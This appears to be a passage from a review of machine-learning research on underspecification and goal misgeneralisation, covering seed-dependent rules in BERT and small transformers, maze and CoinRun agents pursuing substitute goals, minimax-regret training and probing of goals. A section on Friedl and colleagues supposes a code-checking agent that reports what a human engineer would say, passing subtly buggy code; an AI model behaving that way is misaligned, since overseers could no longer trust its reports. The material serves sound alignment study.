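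The smallest example has two units with the sigmoid activation function σ, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Both outgoing weights are 1 and both incoming weights are 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the network gives every input x a score of 1. Raising the second unit's incoming weight to 2 raises that unit's output at x = 1 from 0.5 to about 0.88. To keep the score at x = 1 unchanged, the first unit's outgoing weight has to fall to about 0.24. The score then drops to about 0.24 at x = −1 and rises to about 1.12 at x = 3, so the network now gives larger inputs higher scores. Changing the incoming weight to −2 instead, with the matching compensation, produces a network that gives smaller inputs higher scores, though all three networks give exactly the same score at x = 1.

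Protecting k inputs in this way requires k compensating units whose activities on those inputs are linearly independent. A layer of 100 units with two input features and one output has 300 weights, ignoring biases. With ten protected inputs, this method still allows changes in 270 independent directions.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a separate neural network to discover such changes without telling it how to construct them. The training objective penalised changes to the outputs on the protected inputs, as well as any difference between making two changes in turn and making the combined change at once. It also discouraged solutions that barely moved the weights. The researchers then tested the altered weights on fresh inputs. The errors below are 95th percentiles, as a share of the network's typical output.

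| Network | Protected inputs | Error on protected inputs | Error on fresh inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 | 0.004% | 11.1% |
| Sigmoid | 2 | 0.011% | 1.1% |
| Tanh | 24 | 0.08% | 0.36% |
| GELU | 24 | 0.09% | 0.55% |

The gap is much smaller in the lower rows. More protected inputs could explain some of this, but the weight changes were also smaller. The altered weights typically moved by about 12% in the sigmoid network with one protected input and by 1.5% in the tanh and GELU networks.

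The researchers repeated the experiment on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They protected a passage of 16 tokens, changed one unit in a feedforward layer and adjusted 16 others to compensate. The selected weights moved by about 0.07%. The model's logits changed by 1.5 parts per million on the protected passage and by 22 parts per million on fresh text, again at the 95th percentile. A random change of similar size altered the logits on the protected passage by 193 parts per million. So the compensation works in a real language model, but 22 parts per million is far too small to give the model a different goal. The experiment does not establish whether larger changes could do so while still protecting the passage.

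Protecting an entire training set is harder, because a layer with a few thousand units has too few compensating units to protect billions of unrelated inputs. But if only the outgoing weights change, the number of compensating units needed depends on how many linearly independent patterns of hidden activity the inputs produce, rather than on the number of inputs. In the scoring network, every option with x₁ = x₂ > 0 activates the two units equally, so one compensating unit can protect all of them, as it does when the outgoing weights change from (2, 1) to (1, 2). Likewise, in the mazes where only doors are red, outgoing weight can shift from a door unit to a redness unit without changing any move in training.

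## Repeated training runs that learn different rules

We chose the rival scorers' weights by hand, so they don't show whether ordinary training produces such rivals. Researchers test this by training one network many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and comparing the runs on inputs unlike the training data. The seed is a number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples.

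### One hundred BERTs and underspecification

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples from the same source, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

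The researchers then used a test set designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all of its words. The shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like these, the runs' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, and guessing would have scored 50%. A run that scores 0% applies the shortcut every time, but even the best run hadn't mastered the correct rule, so the runs seem to differ in how heavily they rely on the shortcut. The runs behaved fairly consistently on the other five of the test set's six main categories.

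D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. This is a looser condition than approximate functional non-identifiability, because two networks can each get 84% of the examples right while making different mistakes.

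Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. In the standard model, infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

Real data can leave the same kind of gap. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from the genetic data of a mostly British population. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, much like the two features of the scoring network, so predictors that used different variants were about equally accurate on British people. Their accuracy varied far more on a "non-British" group, and was barely correlated with their accuracy on the British test set (the rank correlation was 0.135). The researchers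 also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. These scored 75.9% ± 0.11 points on the standard test set, but their performance varied much more on shifted images.

Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the runs learned the intended rule, because they may all share the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they suspected were cancerous. The marks helped on the training distribution, so every well-trained run would probably use them.

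Retraining also finds only some of the different rules that fit the training data. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) searched for such rules directly by training several networks together and penalising them for responding to the same changes in the input. Three networks that answered questions about photographs gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data, even though they relied on different parts of the image. Because the penalty encouraged the networks to differ, this result doesn't show how often ordinary training finds such rules.

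### How equal the runs really are

Some of the variation between runs is noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. The smaller model's runs therefore did almost equally well on the training distribution, whereas some of the larger model's runs had learned the task less well. Only runs that do almost equally well on that distribution are good candidates for rivals.

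Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a more striking gap in speech recognition. They fine-tuned one model with six seeds from the same starting weights. On new recordings from the training source, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On recordings from a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the training source did worst here. Raising the training data from 460 to 960 hours and making it more varied reduced the seed's influence on most of the fairness measures. But going from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings increased the variation on the main measure.

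But a speech model that gets more words wrong may still be following the same rule. Showing that training runs learned different rules requires a task where the training data fit two specific rules and a test can show which one a network uses.

### Two rules for forming a question

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Every question in the training data fits two rules. One is to move the main auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does" or "can") to the front, and the other is to move whichever auxiliary comes first.

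The rules disagree on a sentence like "My unicorn that can swim will move." Moving the main auxiliary gives "Will my unicorn that can swim move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Can my unicorn that swim will move?" On test sentences of this kind, a network that always moves the main auxiliary scores 100%, and one that always moves the first auxiliary scores 0%.

The researchers trained networks from 80 random seeds in each setting and varied the other sentences in the training data. Some of these sentences had a clause in the middle, which encourages networks to learn the main-auxiliary rule, and others had it at the end, which encourages the first-auxiliary rule. When 10% of these sentences had the clause in the middle, average accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80%, but few runs scored close to that average. One group scored near 0% and another between 80% and 100%. Even when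 all of these sentences had the clause in the middle, some runs scored near 0%.

Model size also affected the results. When 90% of the material favoured the main-auxiliary rule, three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%, so most of them applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks followed a rule more consistently, but which rule still depended on the seed.

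In another experiment, a larger model did remove the split. The researchers randomised the last layers of Qwen2.5 language models and retrained the models on news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-weight model split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-weight model scored around 25% or higher. But the low-scoring models had failed to learn the answer format, which more capacity can fix. In the grammar task, both groups had learned a rule that worked on every training question, so that task is a closer model of two competing goals, although its networks were tiny and its sentences artificial.

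### Evidence that runs converge

Language models trained on ordinary text look much more consistent. The largest of these comparisons, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size went through similar phases and reached similar accuracy. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in training loss.

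Runs with similar accuracy still answered some questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ended at about 0.5. If answers are spread evenly over four options, this corresponds to two runs agreeing on five questions out of eight. Much of the disagreement could come from weak models guessing, so it is poor evidence that the runs learned different rules, but it does show that runs with similar average scores can differ on many individual questions.

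*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used KL divergence to compare the next-word probabilities of five of the ten runs at each size. The runs first became more similar as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though every run was getting better at prediction. Later, runs of the larger models slowly converged again, while runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

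Convergence also depended on the type of word. Runs converged on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but remained further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended up further apart than they were before training. This fits the earlier argument that a small average divergence only weakly constrains behavior on rare prompts. Fehlauer and colleagues used text from the training distribution, so even the convergence of the larger models is little evidence of how runs compare on unfamiliar text.

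*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) provides more recent evidence of stability. It compares three seeds across 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and configuration. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and the gap was at most 0.16 in nine out of ten cases. A frequent split between 0% and 100% accuracy would have been obvious, but a comparison of three seeds could easily miss a rare one. If one run in ten learns a different rule, three runs will all learn the same rule 73% of the time.

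Whether the random seed matters therefore depends on what one measures. Average performance on ordinary text and many grammatical abilities are stable across seeds. Runs differ widely when the training data fit two rules that give different answers on the test inputs.

### Aligning and averaging two networks

Two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, so comparing the weights of two runs directly doesn't show whether they learned the same rule. It is more informative to undo the reordering, interpolate between the two sets of weights, and compare the networks on inputs from a shifted distribution.

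To undo the reordering, researchers can run both networks on the same inputs and pair the units whose activities correlate most strongly. They then mix the weights,

$$\theta(\alpha)=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,$$

and measure the loss L as α goes from 0 to 1. The barrier is the largest amount by which the mixed network's loss exceeds the corresponding average of the two original losses:

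$$\max_{\alpha}\;\big[L(\theta(\alpha))-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big].$$

The scoring network shows why the order of the units matters when we average weights. Averaging its weights with those of a copy whose two units are swapped gives two identical units, each with input (x₁ + x₂)/2 and an outgoing weight of 1.5. The averaged network scores the options (1, 2) and (0, 3) at 4.5 each, although the original and the copy both score them 4 and 3. Swapping the copy's units back before averaging recovers the original network.

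Git Re-Basin, a method from Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), made this kind of alignment popular. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work on image classifiers as pointing overwhelmingly towards a single basin, meaning a region of weights in which straight lines between trained networks have low barriers. After alignment, separate runs seemed to end up in the same basin.

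A low barrier shows that the mixed networks have a similar loss on the data used to measure it, but the two parents may still compute different functions. For example, the rival scorers with outgoing weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) have no barrier on their training options, because every mixture of those weights adds up to 3, yet they make opposite choices elsewhere.

A high barrier is also inconclusive, because rescaling a unit can create one without changing the function. If we rescale the x₁ unit by a factor of 9 in a copy of the scoring network and average the copy with the original, the unit gets an incoming weight of 5 and an outgoing weight of 10/9, so x₁ counts for about 5.6 in the score instead of 2. Someone who had aligned only the order of the units might mistake this for evidence that the original and the copy compute different functions.

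### Barriers between strategies

Juneja and colleagues applied the test to McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models. They measured barriers on ordinary examples and grouped the models that had low barriers between them. The models fell into two clusters, with 12 in the smaller one. On examples that penalise the word-overlap shortcut, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% accuracy and the smaller one 9.6%. On ordinary examples, their accuracies were 84.4% and 83.9%.

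The order of the units doesn't seem to explain the barriers. When Juneja and colleagues ran the Git Re-Basin alignment within each attention head, the best match it found left every unit where it was. This is plausible for runs that all start from BERT's weights, though the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed a better permutation.

Overall quality doesn't explain the clusters well either. The models that relied most on word overlap tended to be better at avoiding another shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies every clause inside it. A model using this shortcut wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran", and it needs some grasp of sentence structure to do so. Juneja and colleagues conclude that only the models in the larger cluster had learned to use sentence structure.

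The link between barriers and strategies is less clear for other tasks and models. On a duplicate-question task, the two clusters differed more clearly in ordinary performance than on the shifted test. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but pretrained for longer, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. Barriers can therefore be a sign that runs learned different rules, but they don't identify those rules.

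Juneja and colleagues also connected a model from each cluster with a curved path along which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant. The loss on the word-overlap test peaked partway along this path. So gradually changing a network's weights can produce networks that generalise worse than those at either end of the path, while hardly affecting performance on ordinary examples.

### Networks built without exact symmetries

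One could try to avoid the alignment step by designing a network whose units can't trade places. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) study networks in which some weights are fixed before training, in a different pattern for each unit, so swapping two units is no longer an exact symmetry. They call the units identifiable if each feature ends up in the same unit in every run.

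Removing the exact symmetry wasn't enough to produce low barriers. When Bürgin and colleagues fixed the selected weights at zero, separately trained image classifiers still had high barriers, and reordering the units lowered them about as much as it did in standard networks. When they fixed the weights at large random values instead, simple networks had low barriers without any reordering, and deeper ones did to some extent.

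This happens because real inputs vary in far fewer ways than their number of features suggests. Suppose x₂ is always a tenth of x₁ in the data. A unit that can read only x₂ can then produce the same output as a unit that reads x₁ by using a weight ten times as large. If two units swap roles in this way, the network's outputs on the data stay the same. But on the input (1, 0), which breaks the usual relation, only the unit that reads x₁ responds.

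Such an exchange needs larger weights, and training tends to keep weights small. Bürgin and colleagues prove that when the fixed weights are large compared with the trained ones, the penalty for swapping two units grows roughly with the squared distance between their fixed weights. This distance counts only differences along directions in which the data vary. If the data vary in few directions, many units are nearly alike by this measure, and some swaps still carry only a small penalty. In an experiment with 64 units and large fixed weights, averaging two networks without alignment reduced training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in two dimensions and by 6.1 points when they varied in 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks.

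These exchanges can also mislead the alignment step in ordinary networks. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, matching units by their activity may pair a unit that reads x₁ with one that reads x₂, just as a map fitted on red doors could confuse doors with redness. The averaged scoring network will still fit every training option, so to notice the mismatch, a researcher has to think to test inputs where the two features differ.

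## Maze agents that learn different goals from the same reward

A network that moves the wrong auxiliary to the front of a sentence has learned the wrong rule, but few people would say it has a goal. Goals matter more for networks that take many actions in a row, because they can be skilled at reaching the wrong outcome. Researchers usually train these networks by reinforcement learning. The network, or agent, acts in a simulated world, receives a numerical reward when something desirable happens, and gradually takes rewarded actions more often.

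In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

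Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent, off the training distribution, competently pursues a goal other than the one training rewarded. The definition requires competence because an agent that just gets stuck reveals little about its goal. Langosco and colleagues tested a way to tell the two failures apart in a small grid world. They compared how well one can predict an agent's path with and without assuming that it is heading for some square. This method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed if it went to the square where the goal used to be, but only 0.07 if it had memorised one route and moved at random when it started somewhere else.

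The same thing happened in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. A third agent was trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

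### Yellow, or bright in one colour channel

The last result looks like a preference for colour over shape, and Langosco and colleagues found it with several random seeds. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) rebuilt the experiment with smaller mazes and purer colours, which cut training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained over 1,000 agents. In the first 100 runs, which differed only in the seed, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

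The explanation is that computers store each pixel as separate values for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. On a black background, a green line is invisible in the red channel, so an agent that relies on that channel sees only the gem, while both objects look equally bright to an agent that relies on the green channel.

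Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training 100 more agents in mazes with black backgrounds and offering them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Their preference between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the channel explains much but not all of the apparent preference for colour. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape.

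"Reach something yellow" and "reach something bright in the green channel" predict the same choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Their predictions differ for a green line, so an observer needs to include one in the tests before naming the goal. Unusual agents are easy to miss in a small sample. Among 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A researcher who trained ten agents would have had about a 2% chance of getting one like it.

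### Agents with two training goals

Agents with the same reward can learn different goals because of differences in their random seeds or their earlier training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with 8-by-8 mazes that each contained one goal object. The object was a cross, a diamond, a plus or a ring, and it was black, red or blue, giving 12 possible goals. The agent saw the maze as an image, earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step.

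Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then trained copies of each agent further, each on one of the eight red or black goals, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. For later analyses, they trained another 190 agents in mazes that could also contain a distractor, an object that earned no reward, bringing the total to 298.

Each agent's preferences were measured by putting it in mazes with two objects and recording which one it reached first. Adding one new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which make 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. Nothing in training required these choices to form a consistent ranking.

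Brown and Young checked for coherence by giving each object an Elo score, as in chess ratings. If V is the score, an agent should choose object A over object B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}},$$

so a lead of 200 points means choosing A about 76% of the time. They fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This is better evidence of a goal than Mazeika and colleagues' questionnaire, because these agents had to walk to the object they chose. An exact symmetry would leave all of these choices unchanged, while a different training history could change many of them.

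Shape usually influenced preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But the balance depended on the goal. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Brown and Young attribute the general preference for shape to the agents' convolutional networks, a type that earlier work had found to favour shape when classifying images. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent was also convolutional but went for the yellow gem, so the type of network can't by itself determine whether an agent favours shape or colour.

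Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses preferred blue things and diamonds much more strongly than an agent trained only on red crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and developed a weaker preference for the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of two goals with a shared feature could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

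### Predicting preferences from a training history

Brown and Young built a small model, which they call latent policy gradients, to predict all this from the list of goals an agent had trained on. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with a list w of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's features are a list φ of zeros and ones, and the object's value is

$$v = \phi\cdot Sw,$$

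where the matrix S describes how readily each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects another. In a maze with a single object, the modelled agent reaches it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Simulated training changes w to make reaching the goal more likely, but a term of strength τ favours some randomness and stops the value from growing forever. The gradient reaches zero when the goal's value is 1/τ. If training runs to that point, it changes w to

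$$w + \frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\mathsf T}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\mathsf T}\phi.$$

The numerator is how far the goal's value still has to rise, and the rest of the formula divides that rise among the features.

To see how this produces the patterns above, suppose that all features are equally easy to learn and don't interfere with one another, that every value starts at 0, and that 1/τ is 1. Each stage then splits the shortfall equally between the goal's colour and its shape. Training on red crosses gives red and cross 0.5 each. If the agent trained on red diamonds first, red starts at 0.5, so a red cross is already worth 0.5. Red and cross then split the remaining 0.5, gaining 0.25 each.

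| Training goals, in order | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Every agent that finished training on red crosses values a red cross at exactly 1, so these agents do equally well in the mazes they trained on last. But a blue diamond is worth 0 to the agent trained only on red crosses, 1 to the agent that trained on blue diamonds first, and 0.5 to the agent that trained on red diamonds first. That last agent also values a red diamond at 1.25, more than the red cross it trained on most recently.

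The fitted matrix S adds the differences between features. If values start at zero, its published entries imply that cross accounts for about 67% of a red cross's value and red for 33%. For a red diamond, red accounts for 56% and diamond for 44%. This matches how the agents behaved, since one trained on red crosses went mainly for crosses and one trained on red diamonds went mainly for red things.

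The full model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.71% of clear cases counting episodes where the agent reached neither object, and in 79.03% without them. The lower figure is the better guide to how well it predicts a choice between two goals. A version given only the last training goal scored 71.69% on the same measure, so earlier goals matter. A version given all the goals but not their order scored 78.58%, so order matters but accounts for little of the overall variation.

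In a harder test, Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training goal and used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. It did better than treating all outcomes as equally likely, with an average KL divergence from the observed outcomes of 0.185 compared with 0.378.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to identify a network's goal before deploying it, but the predictions used more than training histories. Brown and Young fitted the 57 numbers to agents' off-distribution choices, so someone with a new kind of agent would first have to watch similar agents in unfamiliar mazes. They also trained each agent with only one seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed alone can reverse a preference, so some differences between individual agents may be due to chance. The averages over many agents are more trustworthy.

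### How many training levels must separate the goals

The obvious remedy is to train on levels where the intended goal and its rival require different actions. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and the agent then went for coins wherever they were. The remedy worked less readily in the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region in the top right corner where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

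Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) made the question precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level distinguishing if at least one of the best ways to pursue the rival goal there falls well short on the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every best way to pursue the rival goal is also a best way to pursue the intended goal. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing and an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each level. An agent that always pursues the rival goal loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training that accepts any agent within ε of the best possible average can accept this one.

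Their experiments show that the danger is real. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents given ordinary training went to the corner unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. The keys-and-chests game had a similar threshold. In a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough to make agents follow the cheese instead of the dish. The required share thus depends on the pair of goals, so a designer who doesn't know which other goal the agent might learn can't know the share in advance.

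Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by regret, the gap between the agent's reward in a level and the best possible agent's reward there. A second program, the adversary, searches for high-regret levels for the agent to train on. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of the corner, so those levels soon become common in its training. The ideal version of this method minimises the agent's regret on the worst possible mixture of levels. If an agent can see the whole level, zero regret everywhere is possible, so an agent within ε of the ideal has at most ε regret on any mixture. That rules out a serious failure on any level the adversary could have chosen.

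Existing methods only approximate this. In the corner maze, they all produced cheese-seeking agents when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The strongest version could edit levels and was given the highest reward achievable in each one. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. Without that information, the adversary has to estimate the achievable reward from the best result so far. These estimates were unreliable in the keys-and-chests game, where agents rarely get a good result by chance when chests are scarce, and the level-editing method did worse there than ordinary training.

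When there were no distinguishing levels to start from, the method worked only if the adversary's edits could create some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. In a maze, a programmer can write a rule that rewards reaching the cheese. But the reward often comes from a person's judgement, and that person may be wrong in exactly the distinguishing cases.

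### Truth and what an evaluator would say

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study that situation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let U be the utility function that training rewards, Ũ a rival, and 𝒮 the set of distributions available for training. The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and Ũ if

$$\underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \;=\; \underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]\qquad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal S.$$

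In words, on every training distribution σ, the policies π that are best on average for U are exactly those that are best on average for Ũ. If all the doors in the mazes are red and nothing else is, the mazes are ambiguous in this sense between reaching a door and reaching something red.

Their Lemma 1 concerns a rival Ũ that diverges substantially from U, meaning that on some other distribution every optimal policy for Ũ scores very badly under U. If training may return any agent that is optimal for U on the training distributions, it may return one that pursues Ũ elsewhere.

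The proof constructs an agent that follows a best policy for Ũ on every distribution, including those outside training. Because of the ambiguity, its policies on the training distributions are also best for U, so training may return this agent. On the distribution where the two utilities diverge, its policy is still best for Ũ but by assumption scores very badly under U, so the agent competently pursues the wrong goal there.

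Friedl and colleagues apply this to an agent that checks whether code is correct. A human engineer labels every training example correctly, so the agent can earn a perfect score either by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would say. Later the agent receives code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. An agent that reports the truth calls this code incorrect, while one that simulates the engineer calls it correct. More examples that the engineer can judge reliably won't separate the two policies.

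The outcome is worse if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Matching the engineer then earns more reward than telling the truth, so an agent that maximises its reward has to copy the mistakes. Developers could plant subtle bugs and base the labels on what they know they planted. This would penalise copying the engineer, but an agent could still learn to report only the kinds of bugs that people plant.

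Lemma 1 depends on the premise that training is indifferent between agents that are equally capable on the training distributions. Part of Friedl and colleagues' definition of indifference is that, as far as the developers know, training may return either agent. The lemma therefore proves that a bad outcome is possible under this premise, but not how likely it is. It would not apply to a training method that reliably favoured truthful agents if the developers knew that it did.

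The maze experiments suggest that indifference is a fair description in some cases but not others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's procedure produced agents with opposed preferences when only the seed changed. Brown and Young's agents, by contrast, favoured crosses strongly enough for a simple model to predict it. But a predictable bias is useful only if it favours the intended goal, and a reliable bias towards simulating the engineer would be predictable without being useful.

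### Where the target is and whether the agent will go there

Friedl and colleagues' result covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour, so looking inside the agent could still help. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the obvious place to look was the critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come, while a separate actor chose the moves. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The estimate peaked when the agent was touching the end wall, where the coin had always been during training.

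Anyone who read the goal from the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. The agent's actor and critic had trained on the same rewards but learned different substitutes for the coin.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose activity marked the position of the cheese, even when they moved it far from the corner.

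They then replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze and checked the network's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the network's moves mainly through the position of the cheese. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer, in a single channel, often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese.

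This control was striking but partial. Moving the cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's position. The agent also sometimes ignored the edited position, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese and went to the corner. Copying in activity from a maze whose cheese was far from the corner could make the agent behave as though there were distant cheese and not go to it.

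The channels therefore show where the cheese is, while other parts of the computation affect whether the agent goes there. Mini and colleagues ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the routes to the cheese and the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on three distances, including the one between the cheese and the corner, was right 82.4% of the time. For the same number of steps, the agent was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line. A fair description of the network's goal is thus a rule for when it goes to the cheese and when it goes to the corner, which the researchers found by watching it in new mazes.

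The same problem arises with language models, where experimenters have less control. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on text mazes with instructions to reach a goal square. From the model's internal activity, a non-linear probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of the squares, compared with 39% for a linear probe in one comparison. The non-linear probe usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% would have been correct on the map the probe recovered, so many mistakes may come from the model's imprecise representation of the maze rather than from a different goal.

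Even so, the recovered map matched the model's moves slightly less well than the real maze did. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on the recovered map, compared with about 87% in the real maze. Overwriting the internal activity changed the model's choices only when the researchers did it at every layer at once and at certain positions in the text.

Changing the maze gave a better clue to what the model might pursue. The researchers added a key that opened nothing, and the model picked it up in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one passed the key, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The recovered map couldn't have shown this tendency, because the probe's labels covered the agent, the goal, walls and open squares but not keys.

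## Which of the agreeing solutions training selects

A rival solution that fits the training data matters only if training is likely to find it. Training did find rivals in the maze and BERT experiments, but the researchers had chosen data that two rules would fit. The main reply to the claim under test is that training has a strong inductive bias, meaning it favours some of the functions that fit the data over others. If training nearly always produces the same few functions, and people can work out which ones, the many others hardly matter.

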